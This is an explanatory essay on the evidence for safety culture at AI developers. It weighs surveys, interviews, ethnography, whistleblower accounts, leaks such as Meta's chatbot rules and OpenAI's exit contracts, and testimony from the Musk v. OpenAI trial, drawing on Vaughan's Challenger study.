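*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), an October article on the news site Tech.co, reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. These figures would be alarming if they described the companies that build the most capable models.

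The figures come from a post on Movchan Agency's blog. The agency, a British public relations firm, probably paid for the study itself, since PR companies often run surveys to attract press coverage. It also had a commercial interest in the subject, because PR firms sell advice on companies' public positions. According to Mousicos, many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position.

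It is much less clear who answered. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or salespeople at a firm that has added a chatbot to its website. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) mentions several executives whom Movchan had pitched for interviews, who run smaller technology companies such as Gradient Labs and Zing Coach. If Movchan recruited through contacts like these, most of its respondents may work at start-ups, though that is a guess. Readers would need to know how many people answered, where they worked and how the firm found them before applying the 82% to AI developers.

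Movchan's record is another reason for caution. Tech.eu discusses an investigation by the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré, who found that the firm had pitched stories to reporters through more than a dozen invented PR representatives, complete with biographies. Its founder said the names and pictures came with mailboxes bought from a supplier, and promised it would not happen again. This doesn't show that the survey was flawed, but it is a reason not to accept the firm's word in place of a published method.

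Even a perfect sample would not support the headline. The question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern that felt professionally risky to raise. Someone who once kept quiet about a chatbot misquoting a price would count towards the 82%, and so would someone who hid evidence that a model could help build a weapon. There is also no comparison with other industries, where many people have presumably kept quiet about concerns too. The figure is almost useless for judging safety culture at AI developers.

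The wording of a question can also make two sound surveys appear to conflict. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London study of about 4,000 AI researchers, whose concerns were mostly not about extinction. Both results can be true, because a researcher might put the risk of extinction at 10% when asked for a number but talk about fraud or job losses when asked what worries them. The 2024 survey is also weak evidence about developers' own staff, because most of its respondents were academics.

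### What journalists' interviews add

Journalists recruit people in much the same ways, but usually to establish what happened rather than what share of staff holds an opinion. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, relies on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". They said that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and that there has been debate about whether to train new ones at all.

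With two dozen sources, it is very unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented or exaggerated the dispute. The sources are weaker evidence that "many" employees share the fear, because two dozen people would be about 1% of a company with 2,500 staff, and their accounts of colleagues' beliefs are second-hand. "Familiar with" can also cover people who have only heard about a debate, and Mills spoke to sources both inside and outside the companies. The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement at both companies, but it can't show which side has more support.

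The companies' replies are also informative. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back models even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson disputed that the debate is taking place. The delay Anthropic described is a specific action that another reporter could try to confirm.

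A letter with a known number of supporters gives a firmer minimum than a reporter's "many". Fortune (2026) links growing concern about AI risk to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta. The share of staff who signed would still understate the share who are concerned, since some people would agree with such a letter but be afraid to sign it. Vaguer reports are also difficult to compare over time. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a government-commissioned report whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate", which is too vague to show whether staff are more worried in 2026 than they were then.

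Investigators with more time can interview far more people and compare their accounts with documents. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, draws on around 300 interviews with some 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI staff. That breakdown is more useful than the total because it separates insiders from other interviewees.

The New Yorker's 2026 profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Asked on the record why so many safety researchers had left, Altman said that his "vibes" didn't really fit with much of traditional AI safety. His answer is unusually direct evidence of what a leader values, and readers don't have to trust an anonymous source for it.

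The Decoder also reports that when employees raised concerns about OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon, Altman told them that they might have opinions about particular military strikes, but "you don't get to weigh in on that". This shows how he answered one challenge from staff, which is more than a questionnaire item about "open communication" would reveal. But the exchange was about military policy, so it doesn't show how he would respond to a worrying test result. A profile of a chief executive also concentrates on the top of the company, and the teams that run the tests may work quite differently.

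### Why worried staff can work at a reckless company

Even a perfect survey of staff attitudes would not show how the company behaves. A few executives may set the release date and can overrule everyone who ran the tests. Staff may also go along with decisions that most of them dislike. Suppose each of 100 engineers would refuse to work on a rushed launch if at least 30 colleagues refused first. Nobody refuses first, so the launch goes ahead although all 100 privately oppose it. Other staff may stay because they expect that, if they left, a less careful person would replace them or a less careful company would overtake theirs.

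Changes in reported attitudes can also be misleading. In the company of 1,000 with 200 worried staff, suppose 100 of the worried ones resign in frustration and the company replaces them with people who are not worried. Even if everyone answers the next survey, it will show that the worried share has fallen from 20% to 10%. Managers could present this as progress, although the company has lost half the people most likely to object to a bad decision.

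Earlier interview studies of staff working on "responsible AI", often on problems such as bias and unfairness, found a similar gap between individuals and their organisations. Staff cared about the work but often failed to change what their companies did. In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found that the success of this work depended heavily on a company's structure and incentives, and that companies often acted only under outside pressure, for example from the press. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues described technology workers responsible for AI ethics who struggled to get it taken seriously when a product launch was approaching. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on, and they took a personal risk when they raised problems. Both studies predate the current models and mostly concern other kinds of harm.

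An engineer who thinks the risks are overblown may still test a model thoroughly because the company will not release it until the test is complete. Interviewers can learn more about the culture by asking about particular events. For example, they can ask about the last time a test result threatened a launch date, who objected and what happened to them afterwards. Those answers are also easier to check against other witnesses and documents than a statement about how worried someone feels.

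## Can ethnography be done without entering the company?

Interviewees can describe only what they have noticed, and people seldom notice their own habits. Ethnographers try to get round this by spending months or years among a group, watching what its members do and often joining in, which anthropologists call participant observation. People may put on a performance for a visitor, but few can keep it up for a year. A long stay also lets the researcher see the same situation many times and work out unstated rules. Suppose the engineers at an AI developer respond to every bad safety result by looking for a fault in the test. They might sincerely tell an interviewer that they take bad results seriously. An ethnographer might have to watch ten such results before noticing that nobody ever suspects the model.

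The anthropologist Nader (2011) asks whether ethnographers record what people say they do, how the ethnographer sees them live, or how they want to appear. An ethnographer who is present for the work can compare all three, but one who meets AI staff only at conferences and parties has to infer how they behave in the office.

### What entry makes possible

In the mid-1980s three other Berkeley researchers, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. The US Navy let them aboard aircraft carriers at sea, and the Federal Aviation Administration let them watch air traffic controllers. Their work started the study of high-reliability organisations.

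An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that on a busy flight deck authority moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and that even the most junior sailor could halt flight operations. Officers might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish the sailor for being wrong. The crew was young and changed constantly. The researchers thought the turnover partly helped, because continual retraining stopped people from treating the work as routine. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered round a busy controller's screen to help watch it.

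The researchers could have learned from a rulebook that a sailor is allowed to stop a landing, but they had to spend time on the ship to learn what happens to a sailor who stops one by mistake. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to watch several launches and see whether the people who test the model gain or lose authority as the deadline approaches.

Studying an organisation from the inside also has weaknesses. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and depended on their leaders' cooperation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used archives to document a series of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, in organisations whose safety records had looked excellent. An observer who visited in a good month would probably have missed them.

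### Fieldwork around a closed site

In 1972 Nader urged anthropologists to "study up", that is, to study powerful people as well as poor and marginal ones. She saw that participant observation would usually fail in elite institutions, which can refuse entry. González (2012) lists the three substitutes she proposed: analysing documents, conducting interviews, and "self-analysis", or recording how the organisation treats the researcher. González relied mostly on documents when he studied the Human Terrain System, a US Army programme that placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. Hardly anyone at the Pentagon would discuss the details, but its budget papers listed the mapping software that the teams used, and he learned from military journals that an anthropologist had helped design the programme.

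Hugh Gusterson went further towards replacing participant observation. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he describes arriving in Livermore, California, in 1987 as a graduate student to study the physicists who designed nuclear weapons at the town's laboratory. The laboratory had 8,000 employees, and national security law forbade him to watch any of them at work (Souleles 2018, *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*), so he studied them outside work. He told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that over two years he lived in three houses with people from the lab, went to a variety of churches, and joined the lab's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams.

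Gusterson called his method "polymorphous engagement". In *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations*, Monahan and Fisher quote his definition: the researcher meets informants "across a number of dispersed sites" and collects data "eclectically" from many kinds of source. Gusterson's sources included specialist journals, press coverage, activists' accounts and his friendships with scientists. A physicist talks differently to a fellow churchgoer, a journalist and a professional rival, so a belief that appears in all three settings is probably shared by the group and not just expressed to suit one audience.

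He had expected to find conservatives who feared communist domination. Many of the scientists turned out to be Democrats, some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about three-quarters of his interviewees were active Christians. Most saw little conflict between their religion and their work because they were quite sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. One said he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral. This certainty resembles what Schein calls a basic assumption, and a researcher who expected cold warriors might never have thought to ask about it in a questionnaire. Staff at an AI developer could hold a similar belief, for example that the next model will always arrive in time to fix the faults of the current one.

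Gusterson also concluded that nuclear tests established rank within the laboratory. Young designers served an apprenticeship until they got a test of their own, which tested the designer as well as the weapon. If launches work the same way at AI developers, an engineer could gain standing by releasing a model but not by delaying one, even when the safety framework requires a delay.

Nick Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University, used similar tactics to study companies that build music recommendation software. He told Jerzak (2023) that he began with industry conferences, where he kept meeting the same people, until one of them invited him to study their company. He interned there and also attended hackathons. Patchwork Ethnography (2021), a project on fieldwork pieced together from separate visits, explains that Seaver wanted to understand ways of thinking that many companies and universities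 shared, so no single office was essential to his research.

Seaver expected the developers to have firm theories of musical taste but found that they avoided having any. He also noticed that they tested their software by entering a song they knew and listening to what came back, so their own upbringing affected which results seemed right. Developers of AI models may check a new version just as casually, with favourite questions from subjects they know, and there would be no reason to mention this in an official test report.

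Souleles also found informants through conferences when he studied private equity, the business of buying companies to resell them. He called or emailed 100 firms, and none let him in. He then paid about $200 to attend a one-day conference and collected business cards from a dozen people. Five agreed to talk, and their introductions helped him reach 14 informants from that one event. Over two years he did 103 interviews and attended 16 events. AI developers recruit at the large machine-learning conferences, so an ethnographer of AI could start the same way.

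### The circles around AI developers

There seems to be almost no academic fieldwork from inside a leading AI developer, even from 2025 and 2026. Companies have admitted a few reporters, but reporters rarely stay long enough to see the same kind of decision made several times.

The closest academic research concerns the AI safety community, which supplies some of the developers' staff. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, and keeps reading them after taking a job building language models. An outsider can read many of the same posts,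 and so study some of the assumptions such a person brings to work.

This approach suits a community that does much of its arguing in public. But it can't show whether the student has any influence on a release date, and many employees of AI developers have probably never belonged to the community. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists a second project among Ahmed's work in progress. It is about the working practices of people in AI alignment, the subfield that tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, so it should come closer to showing what people do.

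The journalist Jasmine Sun, who calls her reporting on San Francisco's AI scene an "anthropology of disruption", learned of AI researchers' fears about jobs through off-the-record conversations. She also goes to the scene's parties and conferences, and some of the researchers she interviews are her friends. In her interview with Qureshi, she says researchers have several motives for building a technology that many of them find frightening. Some are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, some think nobody can stop it, and some want to secure their own future before AI creates a "permanent underclass". A few influential people told her that they did not care whether humans stay in control, or would prefer that AIs took over. She does not think this view is common at the companies.

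Sun's most useful finding for research on safety culture is her report that "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. She thinks it discourages young people from going into safety work, though technical safety research seems to suffer less, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. If the label has the same force inside a company, an engineer who wants another week of tests may keep quiet to avoid looking like a doomer, even if no manager would punish the request. Sun's account doesn't establish that the label has this force inside companies, since people may use the word at parties but never in launch meetings.

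Her evidence may also be out of date. She spoke to Qureshi in early June 2026, before the July letter from employees of leading AI companies. Employees may find it easier to admit to worry now that so many colleagues have done so publicly.

### Former staff as ethnographers

Former employees have the long experience inside a company that academics lack, and some ethnographers take jobs to get it. Souleles cites Karen Ho, who worked at an investment bank before she wrote her ethnography of Wall Street. But Ho had research questions and set out to interview people outside her own workplace. A former employee usually writes from memory about one team, and may have decided what the story means before starting to write.

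Calvin French-Owen's blog post *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) shows what insider accounts can offer. French-Owen, an engineer, spent about a year at the company and helped build Codex, its coding tool. He wrote that the staff grew from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in that time, and that the company relied so heavily on the chat service Slack that he received only about ten emails. He also thought that more people worked on safety than outsiders assume, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, and that OpenAI published too little of this work.

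French-Owen's remark about email is easy to believe, because it describes something he saw every day and had little reason to distort. An outside researcher could also learn from it that the record of a disputed decision is likely to be in a chat channel. His remark about safety covers far more than one engineer on a coding product could observe. He said no personal drama lay behind his departure, which makes a grudge unlikely but may also mean he never had a serious safety dispute with a manager.

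People who leave in protest have the opposite problem. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, quotes a passage from Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* about Donald King, an administrator who quit his laboratory and joined the anti-nuclear movement. King had the impression that most employees, like him, had taken their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good. He could speak reliably about his own reasons, but he was guessing at those of thousands of others, and his guess supported the cause he had since joined.

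Several accounts by people who worked on different teams and left for different reasons would be much more useful than a single account. Companies can make such accounts harder to find. In 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting *Careless People*, her memoir of working at Facebook.

### From talk to conduct

The main objection to fieldwork from outside is that people may not act at work the way they talk elsewhere. Yee (1998), in a review of Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites*, points out that secrecy made the book rely on interviews instead of participant observation. Friendship with the lab scientists did not solve this, because they could not discuss secret work even with their families. Some of their wives called themselves "science widows". Gusterson could learn how a designer justified the work, but he could not check whether the same designer cut corners.

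An outsider can sometimes reconstruct an event from interviews. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, held a two-day closed meeting on whether the weapons laboratories needed more nuclear tests. Gusterson later interviewed ten attendees, including O'Leary. Their accounts differed, but all agreed that the meeting had gone badly for the laboratories' directors. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. Gusterson writes that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they were not, and built a consensus among its staff for the new position.

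Ten witnesses' accounts of one meeting are better evidence of conduct than ten people's general impressions, so a researcher could try to collect several accounts of the meeting about a disputed model launch. This would be harder, though, because everyone present may be an employee with equity and so have a reason to protect the company. Several people at O'Leary's meeting had no reason to protect the directors, since she did not work for the laboratories and had invited three physicists who favoured a test ban.

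Ethnographers have two replies to the general objection. One, from Seaver, is that researchers should not assume everything useful is secret. A researcher needs to get inside a company to learn how it makes decisions, but can learn a lot from public events about how people across an industry think. Both matter to safety culture, and fieldwork from outside is much better for studying industry-wide thinking.

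The other reply draws on Nader's self-analysis and treats the way an organisation handles a researcher as part of its conduct, which the researcher sees directly. An ethnographer could record which AI developers answer a request, who sits in on the conversation and which subjects prompt prepared answers. This evidence needs careful interpretation. One venture capitalist's assistant began arranging an interview with Souleles in January 2014 and was still asking him for dates in May, apparently because the venture capitalist was busy. Monahan and Fisher also warn that secrecy does not imply wrongdoing.

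### Sharing the group's outlook

An ethnographer who spends years with a group may come to see the world as its members do. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), Gusterson started out as a peace activist and was struck by how much he liked a Livermore scientist he had debated. Sympathy helped him understand the scientists, but it could also have made him slower to criticise them. Even so, when a warhead designer denied that the United States had a treaty commitment to end the arms race, Gusterson went home angry, copied the treaty and posted it to him.

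Self-interest may be a greater danger than sympathy. Monahan and Fisher describe how researchers win access by working as interns, writing reports or otherwise making themselves useful, and can then censor themselves or let the organisation take over the project as a result. Souleles wore a suit and looked like a young financier, and his informants joked that he was really after a job. He suspects that some held back because of this. The temptation is stronger in AI, where a developer could offer a junior academic several times their salary.

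Readers can judge a study partly by whether it reports findings that the researcher did not expect or the hosts would not have liked. Gusterson expected to find conservatives and Seaver expected to find theories of taste, and both reported that they were wrong. A study of an AI developer would deserve less trust if every observation matched the author's earlier opinions, whether friendly or hostile.

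### Why two fieldworkers can disagree

Nobody can repeat Gusterson's fieldwork, because Livermore has changed too much since 1987. Seaver uses a pseudonym, "Whisper", for the company where he worked, which protects his informants but makes his account harder to check. Findings also depend heavily on who befriends the researcher, so a second ethnographer at the same company might describe a different culture.

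In her study of finance, Ho concluded that a short-term outlook runs through all of Wall Street. Souleles objects that private equity investors own and manage companies for up to ten years. He suggests that Ho's conclusion may reflect how many investment bankers she interviewed, since they mostly advise on a deal and move on. An ethnographer who entered OpenAI through its product team could similarly assume that its safety researchers share that team's outlook.

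Experience at one site can also mislead a researcher at the next. After Livermore, Gusterson interviewed nuclear weapons scientists in Russia. UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists* includes his later admission that he had seen them as a variety of weapons designer when he should have thought of them more as Russians. He also failed to think through the risks to them and to himself. A researcher who went from studying Anthropic to studying a Chinese AI developer could easily repeat the first error, and perhaps the second.

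Souleles says that researchers can't eliminate bias but should acknowledge and reduce it. He tried to reduce his own by meeting many kinds of people at conferences instead of relying on one well-placed friend. He also concedes that, because he never spent time inside a firm, he probably doesn't know what he missed about life in its offices.

Ethnographers of AI developers could make their work easier to check by stating what else should be true if their findings are right. For example, if staff keep quiet at work because they fear looking like doomers, an anonymous survey should find people who held back a concern because of what colleagues would think, including some who weren't afraid of losing their jobs.

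## How far can whistleblower accounts and leaked documents be trusted?

Researchers doing fieldwork around the edges of an AI developer can observe how its staff talk, but they rarely see what staff write to one another about a disputed launch. Whistleblowers, leaks and lawsuits sometimes make those records public. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses a suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it. Companies often dispute that label, and Transformer notes that they may see the person as merely a disgruntled employee. A grudge is a reason to check the person's claims carefully, but the documents they disclose may still be genuine.

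### Five checks

Historians have a routine, called source criticism, for checking documents that reach them through interested parties. For a document from an AI developer, it has five steps:

1. Authenticate it. A researcher can compare copies from two people, check that whoever signed it held that job on that date, and ask the company to confirm it.
2. Establish who wrote it and for whom. Managers who write rules for their own staff have less reason to flatter the company than its press office does.
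3. Ask what is missing, such as earlier drafts, replies and the rules in force at the time.
4. Ask why it surfaced now. The source may be settling a score, helping a campaign or a lawsuit, or may only just have become free to talk.
5. Seek the company's reply, and note which claims it denies and which it passes over.

A leaked memo can be authentic and still repeat a false rumour, so researchers need to check each of its claims separately.

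### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI tied departing employees' vested (already earned) equity to a non-disparagement agreement. Pixel Envy's blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that she had seen the agreement, that it applied for life, and that signers would break it even by admitting it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, the introduction to a collection of case studies, puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

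Altman's reply largely showed that the story was authentic. He confirmed that OpenAI's exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then obtained more papers. Vox reported that a termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles staff equity. The papers gave that company wide power to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it.

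These documents support some claims much better than others. They prove that OpenAI threatened to take departing employees' equity, but not that it ever took any. Gizmodo wrote that they suggest Altman knew about the threat, but his signature proves only that he approved the incorporation papers. He may not have read every clause or known what departing employees were being told.

A researcher can learn about safety culture without settling what Altman knew. Either he knew that his company was using equity to buy silence, or its leaders signed documents containing threats to their own staff without reading them carefully. Hasnain, a blogger, reproduces Vox's account of a leaked message in which Kwon said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Kwon's statement is hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the letter he had signed.

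The most useful missing documents are the drafts and legal advice, which might show who proposed the threat and whether anyone objected. The timing of Piper's first report gives little reason for suspicion. The two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems, had resigned days earlier, and many people were wondering why departing employees said so little.

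According to AIWI, OpenAI later dropped the terms from future contracts and released former staff from existing ones, unless both sides had made the promise. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements. An online post that AIWI cites estimated that the OpenAI agreements had bound more than 500 people, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The others may also have been released, since most people have little reason to announce it.

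### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

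Seven signatories gave their names, so anyone could confirm who they were. The other six signed anonymously, so readers have to trust the organisers about them. News coverage could also be wrong about the named signatories. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described all 13 as former OpenAI employees, but AIWI's list includes Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there.

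The letter's signatories wrote to persuade companies and lawmakers, and confidentiality agreements still limited what they could reveal. They described no particular test, model or manager, so the letter is almost useless for finding out how a company treated a worrying result.

The letter is better evidence about trust. Four of the anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI, and presumably thought it risky to give their names. They may have exaggerated the danger, but staff who fear punishment are likely to keep quiet whether or not the fear is justified. The letter appeared less than three weeks after Piper's first report, when OpenAI had only just begun to release former staff from their promises. Some signatories may therefore have become free to speak very recently.

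OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that staff had an anonymous hotline. The signatories had asked for a route that also reached regulators and outside experts, which an internal hotline does not provide.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a 200-page internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Dawn's reprint of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), describes rules that let chatbots engage children in romantic or sensual conversations, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

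Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed its chatbot guidelines were genuine. The document was intended for the people who built and trained the chatbots, so it was not written to impress the public. According to AIWI, Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. These approvals are more revealing than any single rule because they suggest that people in several departments could have stopped the passages about children and did not.

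The document is much weaker evidence of how the chatbots behaved. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the document defined acceptable outputs, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". It can't show how often a chatbot flirted with a child, or what happened during approval, since a lawyer's failed objection would not appear in the final text.

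After Reuters asked questions, Meta removed the passages about children, and a spokesman called them errors that conflicted with its policies. If they were errors, nobody at Meta had corrected them before Reuters asked. Senator Edward J. Markey's office concluded in a letter that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". That is too strong an inference from one document, which also forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. We can also infer little from the rules about how Meta handles a test that finds a model could help someone build a weapon, which may involve different staff and habits.

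### What a lawsuit brings out

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose information even if it declines interviews. In the stage called discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

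The resulting files include material that no outside researcher could have obtained by asking. A running list of exhibits in The Verge (2026) begins with a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman set out a five-part plan for Musk. Discovery also produced diary entries by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Nobody wrote the 2015 emails with this lawsuit in mind, but lawyers chose which documents to demand and which to show the jury, and they were arguing about a charity's mission, not describing a safety culture.

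The deposition of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, shows how this selection works. In 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. Musk's lawyers did not have the second memo when they questioned Sutskever in October 2025, and his lawyer said this was because they had never asked for it. OpenAI's lawyer also complained that Musk's side had highlighted passages in exhibits before showing them to Sutskever. A researcher who starts from the trial exhibits is therefore using evidence shaped by what the lawyers requested and what they highlighted.

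The memo accused Altman of misleading Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that vets models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, had not asked Kwon, whose legal opinion was in dispute, and did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

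Murati gave her own account in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. AI Directory, a site that summarises AI news, adds that she checked with Kwon, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

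Musk's lawyer presented a more damaging version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, answered that a board could not accept such conduct. It was not his job to establish whether the assumptions were true. If Murati was talking about the same model, as the memo suggests, it did have a review, but someone who read only about Schizer's answer could easily conclude that it did not.

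Murati's version is still worrying. If she is right, the review took place because she checked what her chief executive had told her, and a more trusting or more junior colleague might not have checked.

Other witnesses also mixed direct knowledge with impressions. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, knew from experience that the company had dissolved her team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) According to NeuronFeed, another summary site, she testified that OpenAI had become more like a product company, and that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. To check the claim about India, a researcher could look for the dates of the release and the board's review. The change in atmosphere is harder to check, though Campbell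 was well placed to notice it. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Her testimony is stronger evidence that the board heard these complaints than that the complaints were accurate.

Witnesses' interests need the same attention. Sutskever still held equity in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. This gave him a financial reason to protect it, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible. But Fortune (2026) reports that he changed his mind after Altman's dismissal in November 2023 and signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

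The trial did not resolve any of this, because OpenAI won without the jury having to decide who was right. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that in closing arguments, Musk's lawyer said OpenAI could not win unless the jurors believed Altman, while OpenAI's lawyer said that every other important witness and all the documents supported him. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, and that Musk said he would appeal.

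### What Diane Vaughan found in the full archive

Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster is a good test of how far a partial record can mislead a careful reader. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings did not seal it properly in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before, and managers had overruled them. In the accepted story, NASA managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and knowingly broke safety rules.

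Vaughan, who studied misconduct in organisations, started from that story. The published record appeared to support it. For example, managers had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint that NASA had imposed because of damage to the O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes turning to the full archive of more than 100,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. There she learned that a waiver was a formal procedure under NASA's rules, and that the managers had been following those rules.

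She then had to explain how people who followed the rules had launched an unsafe shuttle. She traced the decisions about the joint back to 1981, when engineers found after the shuttle's second flight that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The design did not allow for any erosion. The engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. The next flight landed safely. When worse damage appeared later, they compared it with damage they had already accepted and repeated the same steps.

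This is the normalisation of deviance, which also seems to explain the unrepaired fault at BP's Whiting refinery. A group departs from its original standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes its new standard. This happens gradually and openly, through the group's own procedures, so its members believe they are being careful. An outsider sees the deviance only by comparing the latest decision with the original standard.

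She argued that pressure to keep flying had influenced what engineers and managers regarded as normal, though this does not make the launch a good decision. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against the launch, continued to blame the managers for their decision that night. The two explanations call for different remedies. Stricter enforcement might stop managers who break rules, but it would do little about rules that let a group accept slightly more risk each time.

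The safety board episode at OpenAI could mislead a reader in the same way. A claim that a model could "bypass" a review sounds like rule-breaking. To judge it, a researcher would need the board's rules at the time, to see whether a new version of an approved model required a fresh review, and its records of how it had treated earlier versions. If each exemption had made the next one seem routine, the episode would look more like normalisation. Musk's lawyers were trying to show that Altman was dishonest, so they had little reason to collect years of uneventful approvals.

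Leaks have the same bias. An anonymous disclosure from April 2025, described by AIWI, concerns OpenAI cutting its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days. Managers may have ignored a rule, or may have shortened each round of tests a little because the previous one had found nothing alarming. The disclosure gives only the start and end of the change, but Vaughan's method depends on the steps in between.

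### Who goes public

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six of these concern named people, and the other 16 concern anonymous disclosures to journalists. All six named insiders tried internal channels before they went outside the company. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google for clarification about a censored search engine it was developing for China before he resigned. AIWI also reports that every named case led to some change at the company.

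This suggests that a public disclosure often means an internal channel has already failed. The collection can't show how often internal channels fail, because it misses employees who had no reason to call a journalist after a manager fixed the problem, and those who gave up. Only some of the named cases come from AI developers, while others concern Tesla's cars and Facebook's social network. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side, so it skipped the fifth check.

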